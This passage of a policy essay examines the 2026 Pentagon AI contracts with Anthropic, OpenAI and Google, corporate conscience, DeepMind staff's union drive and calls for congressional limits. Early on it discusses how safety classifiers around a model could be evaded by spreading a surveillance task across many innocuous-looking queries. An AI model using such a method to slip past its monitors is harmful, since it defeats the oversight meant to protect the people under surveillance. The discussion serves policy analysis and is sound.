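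Suppliers put filters called classifiers around a model to scan both requests and answers, and can update them without retraining the model. Classifiers work best when a single request reveals its purpose, as a request for help with a bioweapon might. Barak argues that even imperfect classifiers can catch mass surveillance, because anyone attempting it would have to get past them on a large scale without being detected. Another commenter replied that each query could look like ordinary data analysis and be harmful only in combination with the others. OpenAI would also be trying this for the first time on a classified network where, as the commenter understood it, the company retains no data. The commenter thought it a stretch to be even 50% confident that OpenAI could stop a department acting in bad faith. Barak conceded that detecting surveillance would require different methods from those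 used for biology or hacking. The commenter's argument is stronger, because a pattern spread over many queries is hard to find without a record of them.

A supplier can also choose where the model runs. OpenAI's cloud-only arrangement keeps its models off "edge" devices such as drones, which the company says makes it impossible for them to power fully autonomous weapons. Barak doubts that anyone would have run a killer drone from a large model in the cloud, because the main attraction of an autonomous drone is that it keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link. Cloud deployment still allows a more likely use, which is helping people select targets. Barak thinks OpenAI's models may eventually do that, and that the company should test them very thoroughly first.

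### The Anthropic, OpenAI and Google terms compared

None of the three contracts is public in full. OpenAI has published excerpts, but The Intercept (2026) reported that in early March neither the company nor the government would release the full contract. Google has never confirmed its terms. The reported terms come from one anonymous source, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, and Reuters could not verify them. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, publicly described it in much the same way, which makes the report more credible. Anthropic's terms are known from the court record and accounts of the talks.

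| | Anthropic's two restrictions | OpenAI's agreement, as amended | Google's agreement, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic surveillance | Bars mass surveillance of Americans, even where lawful | Bars intentional surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws", and mentions purchased data | States that the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |
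| Autonomous weapons | Bars weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely | Bars independent direction of weapons where law or department policy requires human control | Has the same "should not be used for" wording, and mentions target selection |
| Who interprets the limit | Both parties, since the limit does not depend on what the law allows | In practice the department, which applies the laws and policies that the clauses cite | The department; Google has no veto over lawful decisions |
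| Who can verify compliance | Not Anthropic, which cannot see how the department uses Claude | OpenAI, by its own account, through classifiers and security-cleared staff | No known right for Google to check |
| Duty to alter safeguards on request | None known | None, by OpenAI's account, since it keeps "full discretion" | Yes |

OpenAI's weapons clause forbids very little that existing rules do not. It applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the department writes the policy. The company's third red line, against high-stakes automated decisions, depends on the same laws and policies. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen it. Tillipman finds limited support for this. The weapons clause cites the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, but the contract cites the surveillance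 laws without specifying a version. Even if the directive were fixed at that version, it would leave room for fully autonomous weapons.

The surveillance clause changed within days. The first version barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information and defined this by reference to existing law. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and some users boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy" and approached Emil Michael to change it. The parties had agreed on new wording but not formally signed it when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported it. The new wording bars deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with personal data that the government buys. OpenAI added that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would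 need a separate agreement to use its services.

Lawyers have disagreed about how much this achieves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI called it a significant improvement on surveillance but noted that it did not change the weapons clause. Tillipman worries about the word "intentionally", because a system might find information on Americans while doing some other task. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, thought the language could be a welcome new restriction if the department applied it in good faith. In remarks that Mowshowitz reproduces, he then played an "evil" department lawyer and argued that "surveillance" is a technical term in intelligence law that does not cover the analysis of purchased data. This reading looks strained, because the amendment expressly names purchased data and would be pointless if "surveillance" excluded it. His argument that "tracking"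 and "monitoring" imply watching someone over time is harder to dismiss. On that reading, a one-off search for everyone who visited a certain mosque and then booked a certain trip might fall outside both terms.

The department thus accepted OpenAI's limit on purchased data, though it had reportedly refused a similar one from Anthropic. Tillipman attributes this to how the two companies framed their limits. Anthropic asked for prohibitions independent of the law, while OpenAI tied its own to laws that the government interprets first and, during an operation, often alone. Anthropic's lawyers were wary of this discretion. According to Mowshowitz, they objected to a Pentagon clause promising human oversight and a way to override the system "as appropriate", because the department would decide what was appropriate.

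Google's reported terms accept a similar qualification, "appropriate human oversight and control". They are also weaker in form, because the phrase "not intended for" reads more like a description than a promise. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites experts who say this wording puts no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Bullock read the deal as obliging Google to remove any technical safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. He cautioned that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract may undermine its assurances too.

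Biddle, using contract records that The Intercept obtained, reports that OpenAI's amendment of February 27 provides for company engineers who work alongside the military, including at combatant commands. The amendment also has a section called "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it. The papers on Google and xAI contain no such section, which proves little because the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks. OpenAI told Biddle that its signed agreement allows no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", a broader ban than the clause it has published.

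The same records led to a dispute over how often OpenAI's model may refuse requests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a version of the contract that called for "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed to that version. OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, denied this, saying that the department had proposed the wording in a draft, that OpenAI had rejected it, and that the final contract omits it. The Pentagon also says that version was a draft. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received is marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the version was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The evidence does not settle who is right,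 but on either account the department asked for the wording, so it was trying to loosen limits in the model's training as well as those in the contract.

By the department's own reasoning, OpenAI's control over its classifiers should trouble it more than Anthropic's restrictions, which no technical measure enforced. A classifier could block a lawful use that the contract permits, and the published clauses do not settle which should prevail. Tillipman infers the department's answer from the January memorandum's opposition to usage policies. Altman told employees he hoped that OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them", meaning its layers of safeguards. On that description, the safeguards depend on the department's willingness to tolerate them and on how good competing models are. Altman expected at least one rival,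 probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted.

### Whether a company may act on conscience

The economist Milton Friedman made the best-known argument against corporate conscience in a 1970 *New York Times Magazine* essay. He wrote that a manager is the owners' employee and should run the business as they wish, which generally means making as much money as possible within the law and ordinary ethical custom. He argued that a manager who gives up profit for a social cause is spending other people's money, in effect taxing the owners and deciding how to spend the proceeds, which are jobs for elected officials.

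A critic could apply Friedman's argument to Amodei, who risked losing a large customer over a view about surveillance. But the argument applies equally to managers who give up profit for patriotic reasons. Amodei wrote that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and Friedman's reasoning counts against that too, unless the owners wanted it. It also counts against the claim by Palantir's executives that technology firms owe the country their engineers' help. Friedman also opposed compulsory service, and in the year his essay appeared, a presidential commission he sat on recommended ending the draft.

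Friedman accepted that owners may want something other than profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance the owners' financial interests against a stated public purpose, so its investors knew that profit would not be the only aim. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales extend the point to ordinary companies. Friedman advised firms to earn money and let their owners give it to good causes, but Hart and Zingales reply that this works only if the owners can undo a harm as cheaply as the firm can avoid it. A shareholder cannot, for example, use a dividend to restore the privacy of people a government has watched with the firm's product. Hart and Zingales would put such choices to a shareholder vote, which would at least show whose moral views the company was following.

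Kenneth Goodpaster and John Matthews argued in *Can a Corporation Have a Conscience?* (1982) that a company can have something close to a conscience, because an organization can gather facts, consider its effects on others and build respect for people into its procedures. Manuel Velasquez replied in *Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do* (1983) that only human beings form intentions and act on them, so the blame for a company's acts belongs to its members. If Velasquez is right, this weakens Anthropic's case less than one might expect, because the duty not to help with a serious wrong then falls on Amodei, his directors and the engineers personally. They can hardly meet that duty by pointing to the shareholders.

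In a later debate about companies' political role, Andreas Scherer and Guido Palazzo argued from 2007 onward that large companies already perform political functions where governments cannot or will not protect people's rights, and that they should therefore justify what they do in public discussion. Waheed Hussain and Jeffrey Moriarty (2018), in *Accountable to Whom?*, object that this gives companies a supervisory role when they should be supervised themselves. Their criticism has more force against a firm that wants to help write the rules for military AI than against one that declines a task and leaves the rules to others. Amodei did reasonably well by Scherer and Palazzo's standard, because he published his limits and his reasons for them. Outsiders cannot judge the limits in Google's contract because Google has not published it.

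### Private power over public decisions

The main objection to this view is that citizens cannot vote out a company's directors, so the directors' power is not accountable to the public even when their motives are good. Appeals to conscience can also support opposing causes. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the US Supreme Court allowed family-owned companies to leave certain contraceptives out of their employees' health insurance because the owners had religious objections. Anyone who supports Anthropic's limits but opposes that ruling, or the reverse, needs a principle that distinguishes the two cases regardless of which outcome they prefer.

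Anthropic's defenders can reply that refusing to sell to the government is not commanding it. A fair test is to compare the government's position after a refusal with its position if the firm had never existed. In February the department could still do everything it could have done without Anthropic. The Hobby Lobby companies differ on this test because their employees depended on them for insurance. Anthropic's refusal would have resembled command if the company had cut off troops who relied on Claude, or had used the threat of withdrawal to extract an unrelated policy change. Amodei's offer of a handover ruled out the first. On the second, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic* that the surviving emails between Amodei and Michael concern safeguards on Claude's use.

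Companies also gain power over public decisions by agreeing to work with the military. Under the 2025 contracts, all four AI firms agreed to give the department feedback on its AI strategy, to join it in simulated crises and to forecast the risks of their own products. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Biddle that letting firms judge those risks is a conflict of interest and a "subversion of democratic processes". The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* finds that industry leaders are taking a larger part in policy on buying, testing and overseeing technology in which they have a financial stake. Seng (2026), in *Palantir, OpenAI und Google*, argues that the mutual dependence between the Pentagon and its suppliers moves power from the state to a handful of companies. A contract for "any lawful use" does nothing to reduce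 this influence, so concern about private power applies at least as much to the firms that signed as to the one that refused.

The other reply, that the buyer can go elsewhere, is weaker here than in most markets because very few firms make frontier models. At the end of February, Claude was the only large language model in working use on the classified networks, according to Mowshowitz. xAI had accepted the department's term, but Axios reported that Grok was not seen as a full alternative. On the evening of February 26, Altman told his staff that OpenAI had the same red lines as Anthropic, and OpenAI signed with the department a day later. If OpenAI and Google had both insisted on limits that bound the department, the department would have had no leading model on its own terms.

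Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) lists eight suppliers, which makes the market look wider than it is. Four of them (Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle) mainly sell chips, software or cloud computing. The others are OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and Reflection, a start-up that makes open models. The department could switch suppliers in 2026, but switching took months and depended on rivals being willing to accept its term.

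This reply creates a problem for the refusing firm. If a rival steps in at once, the firm has no power over the public decision, but its refusal protects no one from the use it objected to and only keeps the firm from taking part in it. If no rival will step in, the refusal does protect people, but it also gives the firm the power that critics fear. Amodei's concern for democratic values is about what happens to citizens, which suggests he would want a refusal to prevent the use. Yet by conceding that the department may choose another supplier, he accepts that a refusal may not prevent it.

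Competition law limits the danger somewhat, because it restricts agreements among rivals not to serve a customer. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI thought it could not legally compare terms with Anthropic during the talks. But the law does not prevent several boards from reaching the same view separately. An older remedy exists for markets where the public has no other supplier. English and American law required innkeepers and carriers to serve all comers, and legislatures later imposed similar duties on railways and telephone companies. Those duties came from courts and statutes rather than from one powerful customer, and they protected every customer on similar terms. They also had exceptions, such as for goods that a carrier was not equipped to carry safely. If a legislature imposed such a duty on AI firms, Anthropic could still argue that its models were unfit to run autonomous weapons,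 at least until they improved, but it would find it much harder to keep its restriction on lawful surveillance.

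## The view that workers may refuse military work and bargain over it

After a firm agrees to supply the military, its employees have to build and maintain what it sells. When Google made its agreement with the Pentagon in April 2026, some of the people who work on its models objected that their managers had committed them to work they would not have chosen. Workers in this position may claim that they are free to decline a task or resign, that they may press the firm to turn down a contract, or that they should have a formal right to refuse military work or a say in whether the firm takes it.

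Almost everyone accepts that an engineer may resign, because the alternative is forced labour. Refusing a task while keeping the job needs more justification, because the employer still pays the engineer and colleagues have to do the work. Staff who press the firm to drop a contract are seeking a decision that would also affect customers and shareholders, although managers can still refuse. A formal right to bargain over contracts would limit managers' power to refuse, so its supporters have to show that employees deserve a say even when managers are right about the contract.

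### Complicity in what the military does

The usual argument for refusing is that the work would make an employee complicit, meaning that she would share responsibility for a wrong someone else commits because she contributed to it. The philosopher Christopher Kutz applies this idea to the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945 in *Complicity* (2000). So many aircraft took part that no single crew made a noticeable difference, but Kutz argues that each airman still shares responsibility for the destruction because he intentionally did his part in something the crews were doing together. An engineer who adapts a model to pick targets also knowingly does her part, even though she is one of thousands and the military would probably do the same thing with the same model without her. The argument applies less strongly to a colleague who improves the model's grammar, since she means to help build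 a general product and may have no military purpose in mind.

Chiara Lepora, a doctor who had worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the political philosopher Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They express the blame for a complicit act as (R × B × C) + (R × S). B is how bad the main wrong is, and C is how much the act contributes to it. R is how responsible the contributor is for her own act, which depends on whether she acted freely and knew what she was contributing to. S is how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. The formula helps to organize a judgment, though nobody can measure these quantities. Someone who had no way of knowing about the wrong bears no blame, however bad it was. Someone who acted freely and knowingly but contributed very little bears little blame, unless she also wanted the wrong to happen. Lepora and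 Goodin add that a complicit act can still be the right one. Their main examples come from humanitarian aid, such as feeding refugees in camps that the perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide controlled.

These arguments apply only if the military work contributes to something wrong. If a war is just and the armed forces use a model with care, the model's makers are not complicit in any wrong, and an engineer who refuses may leave people less well defended. Unless they are pacifists, staff who object therefore need a reason to expect serious wrongdoing. They also need to explain why they may keep paying taxes that fund the same operations. The best answer is that the state compels them to pay, whereas they chose their jobs and can leave.

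### What the engineering codes ask for

Engineers can also appeal to their professional bodies' codes. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) code commits members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". Under the 2018 Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) code, computing professionals must avoid harm, and when a system is meant to cause harm, they must make sure the harm is ethically justified. They must also report signs of dangerous risks, and if their leaders do nothing, the ACM accepts that it may be necessary to "blow the whistle".

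Neither the ACM code nor the IEEE code forbids weapons work, and many IEEE members do it for a living. The ACM's wording on intended harm even seems to have been written with such work in mind. Both codes rule out the excuse that an engineer only did what her employer asked. They help less in deciding whether a particular contract is wrong, because the public includes both the people an army protects and the people it may kill by mistake.

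The codes also have little force at work. A doctor who breaks her profession's rules can lose her licence, but programmers generally need no licence, and the most the ACM can do is end someone's membership. A manager is therefore free to ignore an engineer who cites the code when refusing work, even though the code gives her a good reason to refuse.

### Civilian staff on a general-purpose model

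In 1974, workers at a Rolls-Royce factory in East Kilbride, Scotland, refused to service jet engines belonging to the Chilean air force, which had bombed the presidential palace in a coup the year before. They knew who owned the engines and what the aircraft had done. A researcher who works on Gemini has no such specific job to refuse, because Google sells the same family of models to offices, schools and the Pentagon, and improving them for one customer usually improves them for all. On classified networks, only people with security clearances can see how the military uses the model, and Google has no known right to check.

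A civilian employee may object to military uses far removed from her own work, as Sofia Liguori did. Liguori, an Italian trained in theoretical physics, joined Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory in London, in May 2023. *Nice face of the devil* (Breese, 2026) reports that when she joined she knew nothing about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel. She worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. She learned more about Nimbus on maternity leave, and soon after she returned in August 2025 she wrote to her immediate colleagues urging them to act. She also tried to persuade executives to end Google's part in Israeli military operations. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped work the day after Google announced its classified contract with the Pentagon, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned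 in October 2026.

Her reasons went beyond the two contracts. In her resignation letter she wrote that she no longer believed the technology would have "a net positive impact on society", and that racing to deploy AI agents at this moment in history was a terrible idea. She told Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, that she had also lost motivation for her daily work. On Lepora and Goodin's formula, she was hardly complicit in any military operation, because her work on power grids contributed almost nothing to one and she did not share its purpose. She gave Breese a better explanation, that she had been "building the nice face of the devil", meaning that projects like hers gave the company a good name. Those projects contributed indirectly if a good name helps Google recruit researchers who then work on Gemini.

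Secrecy is a harder problem for the colleagues who do work on Gemini. They know roughly what the contract allows but not what the military has done under it. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, they cannot estimate how bad the wrong is, or even tell whether there has been one. They can reasonably judge by the contract, since their employer agreed to terms that hide what the military does. But they are then refusing because of a risk, and two careful people can disagree about its size. That is a good reason to respect an individual's refusal, but a weaker reason to let one person's estimate bind everyone else.

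Employees also need to be free to talk about what they know. Liguori spoke publicly despite a clause in her contract that barred her from disparaging Google for life. Other DeepMind staff protested that the clause could silence warnings about AI risks, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Google said it would ease the terms for new employees. Breese reports that in early November an executive told UK staff that Google would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticize the company.

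### Pressing the firm from inside

Alex Turner, who campaigned against the Pentagon deal, tried persuasion before he left DeepMind. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he says he wrote a proposal for contract limits, and that experts in military and surveillance law praised the proposal. He sent it to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who passed it to senior policy staff. They did not act on it before Google signed the deal. Turner says senior managers had insisted Google would not sign.

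This kind of pressure is easy to defend. Turner offered his managers an argument and some draft language, and they remained free to reject both. Staff often understand a model's weaknesses better than the executives who sell it, so a firm that discourages such advice will make worse decisions. Pressure is harder to defend when staff threaten to stop work, because managers may then give in without being persuaded. Even so, threatening to withhold one's labour is an ordinary part of bargaining, and firms make similar threats to their customers.

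Protesting also carries risks for workers. Reason's *Retaliation Lawsuit Against Google by Ex-Employee Who Engaged in Anti-Israel Protests* (2026) reports that a US court let part of the former employee's retaliation claim against Google go ahead and dismissed the rest.

Turner holds senior colleagues to a stricter standard. Hassabis and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. In Transformer's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind Pentagon deal then quit*, Turner argues that an honest signer must explain how staying fits the pledge, say that he no longer holds it, or quit. Turner thinks Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to leave and infers that he made no such threat, but both claims are guesses.

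Some employees stay because they hope to steer the company. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organization's faults are often the first to leave, and those who remain are then less likely to complain. But complaints also carry more weight when managers believe the complainer might leave, so employees who stay in order to influence the company lose much of that influence if they have decided to stay whatever happens.

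### The Google DeepMind union drive

Some DeepMind staff want rights that do not depend on persuading their managers. Their campaign began in February 2025, when Google's parent company, Alphabet, dropped a pledge not to use AI for purposes such as weapons development. In early May 2026, days after the Pentagon deal, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted on whether to seek recognition, which would oblige the company to negotiate with the union. The CWU put support at 98%. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes a DeepMind spokesperson as saying that "there has been no vote to unionize". Both statements are accurate, because only existing union members had voted. The published accounts do not give their number.

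The CWU and a second union, Unite, then wrote to Google and gave it ten working days to recognize them or agree to mediated talks. The staff wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore the old pledge and create an independent ethics body. They also asked for an individual right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds, which CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) calls a "right of moral refusal".

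Google rejected voluntary recognition on May 19 but offered to talk through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reports that the two sides then had 20 working days for talks, which they could extend. If the talks failed, the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body that can require an employer to recognize a union.

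They applied on November 12, and Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of reporting by WIRED, says they asked the committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. John Chadfield of the CWU complained that managers had left the talks to personnel staff, who treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides of the question. The ballot would cover roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles by WIRED's count, or 1,200 by Steinhorn's.

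No ballot of DeepMind's staff had taken place by December 1, though headlines about staff "voting to unionize" have caused some confusion. Steinhorn wrote that day of an "upcoming union election", and in mid-November the organizers expected one within months. Neither account gives a date or mentions an order from the Central Arbitration Committee, which has several decisions to make first. For another employer, Sapphire Technologies, the committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) lists separate rulings on whether to accept the application, which workers it covered and whether to grant recognition.

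### Pay, hours and holiday

Winning the ballot might not get the staff what they asked for. Google described the unions' request in May as one to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Employees told Steinhorn that managers now argue negotiations can cover only those subjects, not whether staff work on particular contracts or technologies.

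This is right about what the law can force on Google. Under the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, recognition that the committee imposes covers pay, hours and holidays unless the two sides agree to add more. The unions know this, and Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asks for bargaining on exactly those three subjects. The petition is part of an older campaign across Google UK, which grew out of layoffs and complaints about pay and grievance procedures. But nothing in the Act stops Google from negotiating about military work. A recognized union could also make trades, such as accepting a lower pay rise in return for a right to refuse military work.

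British strike law makes a similar distinction. It protects strikes over matters such as pay, the allocation of work and job duties. A strike over whether an engineer must work on a targeting system would probably be protected. A strike to make Google cancel a Pentagon contract might not be, because a court could decide it was mainly political. The individual right to refuse is therefore the more realistic of the staff's demands, although the law does not oblige Google to grant that either.

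### How much a right to refuse would protect

British law already gives some workers a right to refuse work on grounds of conscience. The Abortion Act 1967 excuses people with a conscientious objection from participating in an abortion, except where they must act to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury. In *Greater Glasgow Health Board v Doogan* (2014), two senior midwives argued that the right also excused them from supervising colleagues who took part. The UK Supreme Court ruled against them and limited the right to people with a hands-on role.

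If Google granted a right that narrow, an engineer could decline to adapt Gemini for choosing targets. The company would lose little, since an unwilling engineer is unlikely to do such work well. Google could also copy the exception for emergencies, so that nobody could abandon an urgent repair to a system that troops were relying on. But the right would not have helped Liguori, whose own project was civilian, nor would it help a researcher who trains the general model. A right broad enough to cover that researcher would let most of the laboratory refuse most of its work while still receiving full pay.

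Those employees could get what they want only by influencing the contract itself. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff might seek a place in ethics reviews, in decisions on deployment or on Alphabet's board. Germany has gone furthest in this direction. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers' representatives hold half the seats on the supervisory board, but the shareholders can choose the chair, who has the casting vote. The arms maker Rheinmetall operates under these rules and still makes tanks. In 2024 the metalworkers' union IG Metall joined the arms industry's trade association in calling for a stronger defence industry. Staff with a vote could still be outvoted on military work, and some would vote for more of it.

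The political scientist Robert Dahl made a well-known case for such a vote in *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985). He argued that a firm governs its workers much as a state governs its citizens, so if citizens are entitled to vote on how they are governed, workers are too. This is a good argument for giving workers a say over hours, safety and the tasks they have to do. It is less persuasive for a contract with the Pentagon, which mainly affects soldiers, the people they protect and the people they attack. If being affected by a decision entitles someone to a vote on it, these people have a better claim than the staff of a London laboratory.

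### Whether the staff are representative

Nobody elected Google's engineers, so they have no more right than its directors to make defence policy. This objection does not apply to an engineer who declines to take part, because she is deciding only what she does herself. It is stronger against staff who want to decide what the company does. Those staff may not speak for their colleagues, since more than 600 employees signed the letter against the Pentagon deal but Alphabet employs about 190,000 people.

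The best-known survey on the question was published in 2020. Catherine Aiken, Rebecca Kagan and Michael Page of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, asked 160 AI professionals in US industry how they felt about working on AI research funded by the Defense Department. Roughly three quarters felt positive or neutral, and about a quarter felt negative. More were willing to take part when the project had a humanitarian purpose. Those who saw reasons to take part mentioned interesting problems and access to special resources, while the most common worry was how the department would use the results.

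In a survey published in 2021, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences about particular military uses of AI. They found that 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. The two surveys' headline figures differ, but in both, opinion depended heavily on the use. Either survey is therefore hard to apply to an "any lawful use" contract, which covers both logistics and weapons.

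Both surveys predate ChatGPT and the war in Gaza, and people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. Later surveys have been larger but have mostly covered other topics. Katja Grace and colleagues, for example, questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 about the pace of progress and the risks that worried them, but not about their willingness to do defence work. A secret ballot at DeepMind would reach more of the relevant people than any of these surveys, but they would be voting on whether to have a union, and someone might vote yes because of pay or job security. The organizers could learn more by adding a separate poll on military contracts.

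Staff who oppose the Pentagon deal may not be a majority, then, even at DeepMind. An individual's right to refuse the work does not depend on majority support, since conscientious objectors have usually been a minority. But staff would need a majority to demand on behalf of the workforce that Google cancel its contracts, and they have not yet shown that they have one.

### Foreign nationals

Many of the people who build these models are not citizens of the country whose army uses them. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied leading AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 and found that about as many had earned their first degree in China as in the United States. DeepMind's staff are mostly in London, and Liguori is Italian. Critics can fairly ask why such people should have any influence over American defence.

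Foreign employees of American firms have no claim to speak for American voters, which is a good reason not to give them control of a Pentagon contract. A government may also bar them from secret work, and US security clearances generally go only to citizens. But the duty not to help with a serious wrong does not depend on citizenship. The "moral debt" that Palantir's executives invoke has little relevance to an Italian who works in Britain. She cannot vote for the American officials who decide how to use her work, so refusing is one of the few ways she can avoid supporting a policy she thinks is wrong.

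### When someone else will do the work

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the classic example of this objection in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, opposes chemical and biological weapons but can take a job in a laboratory that develops them. If he turns it down, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. If only the results matter, George should take the job and work slowly. But Williams thought that George is specially responsible for what he himself does, and that a theory that requires him to drop his deepest commitments whenever someone worse would take his place treats him as a mere channel for producing good results.

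Williams's reply works better for resignation than for the union's other aims. An engineer who resigns because she does not want to do the work herself gets what she wanted even if someone replaces her, but if her aim was to protect people from the work, she achieves nothing if someone else does it. Kutz's and Williams's arguments both support the engineer who resigns, but staff who campaign to change the company's contracts want a different outcome, so they have to show that their campaign might produce one.

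Workers have some grounds for thinking they have bargaining power. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that researchers with their skills are scarce and that the laboratory has avoided layoffs for years because it worries about losing people. Liguori suggested that the companies behind the leading models could not withstand a strike, though she said the staff were not close to one. But Steinhorn is plainly sympathetic to the union, and employees whom Nolan interviewed were gloomier, saying that layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry had weakened their bargaining power. The employees who spoke to Steinhorn want to organize before AI can do more of their work, because companies may then claim that researchers are replaceable too.

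## The view that the legislature should set the limits

The military can usually replace a supplier or an engineer who refuses, but the replacement has to obey the same laws. This is one reason several legal scholars argued in 2026 that Congress should set the limits on military AI. They thought the Department of War and Anthropic should not have been settling questions about surveillance and weapons in contract talks, whichever side had the better answers.

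### Statute instead of contract

Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, made this case in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, a week before Hegseth's deadline. He accepts part of each side's argument. He agrees that Anthropic has no duty to sell without conditions, but also that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military a fighter jet and then choose its missions. He thinks the two points are easy to reconcile in principle, because Anthropic can keep its red lines and lose the contract. But he is troubled that the rules then come out of "bilateral haggling between a defense secretary and a startup CEO".

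If Anthropic keeps its limits, he points out, the government can buy an unrestricted model from someone else. A law banning a use would apply to any model the department bought, and it would stay in force under the next president unless Congress repealed it. It would also help firms that want limits, since no rival could win the contract by offering a use that the law forbids. Anyone could read the law, whereas the public has seen only excerpts and redacted copies of the AI contracts. An essay in Lawfare calls the present arrangement "regulation by contract" and argues that procurement rules were not designed to settle such questions.

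Rozenshtein also asks readers who side with Anthropic to imagine that a more conventional president takes office in 2029 and that xAI refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Many of those readers would want the president to be free to drop xAI. Even Anthropic's red lines look less simple to him when he sets Trump aside, because autonomous weapons might reduce casualties in some situations. Reasonable people disagree about such trade-offs, and he thinks Congress should make them.

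Congress could also control deployments one at a time. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes that the executive obtain congressional approval before it uses advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. If Congress failed to act, those uses would stay off limits, whereas under ordinary legislation the department may do whatever Congress has not banned.

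Both sides of the February dispute have appealed to Congress's authority. Emil Michael called Anthropic's position undemocratic and said, as quoted by Lawfare, that he would not let a company dictate policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". Amodei wrote that mass surveillance is legal only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI, which is in effect an argument for new legislation. Michael treats a use that Congress has not banned as allowed, while Amodei treats it as one that Congress has not yet dealt with. Amodei's reading is closer to the truth on AI in weapons. Newswav reports that Senator Slotkin told witnesses at an Armed Services Committee hearing that they had "really no law" to go by.

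### Surveillance with purchased data

Amodei's example of purchased records shows how much the law leaves unregulated. Suppose a military intelligence agency buys a year of location and web-browsing records for the residents of a mid-sized American city. Data brokers assemble such records from phone apps and online advertising, usually under an advertising number instead of a name. But the place where a phone spends each night indicates a home address, and public registers link the address to a person. Analysts could identify a few people this way by hand, but an AI system could identify residents across the whole city, add the clinic, church and political meetings that each one visits, and list everyone who read about a protest and then attended it.

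The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the government generally needs a warrant to search where people can reasonably expect privacy. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that this protection does not cover records people have handed to a bank or a phone company. It made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), ruling by five votes to four that the police had needed a warrant to get a week of a suspect's location history from a phone company. The majority reasoned that such a history reveals nearly everything about a person's movements.

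The agency would answer that *Carpenter* concerned records the police had forced a company to hand over, whereas a broker sells willingly to many customers. The Defense Intelligence Agency took this position in a 2021 memorandum to Senator Ron Wyden. Its critics reply that the resident loses the same privacy either way, and that the Court cared about what the records reveal. The critics seem to read the Court's reasoning more accurately, but the majority called its decision narrow and declined to consider collection for national security. Even if the purchase is lawful only on a technicality, courts do not usually treat analyzing data the government already holds as a further search. So residents have the least protection against the step AI makes easy, which is joining the records into profiles. They would also struggle to sue, because they would not know that the agency had their data.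 In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the people suing could not show that the government had intercepted their own communications.

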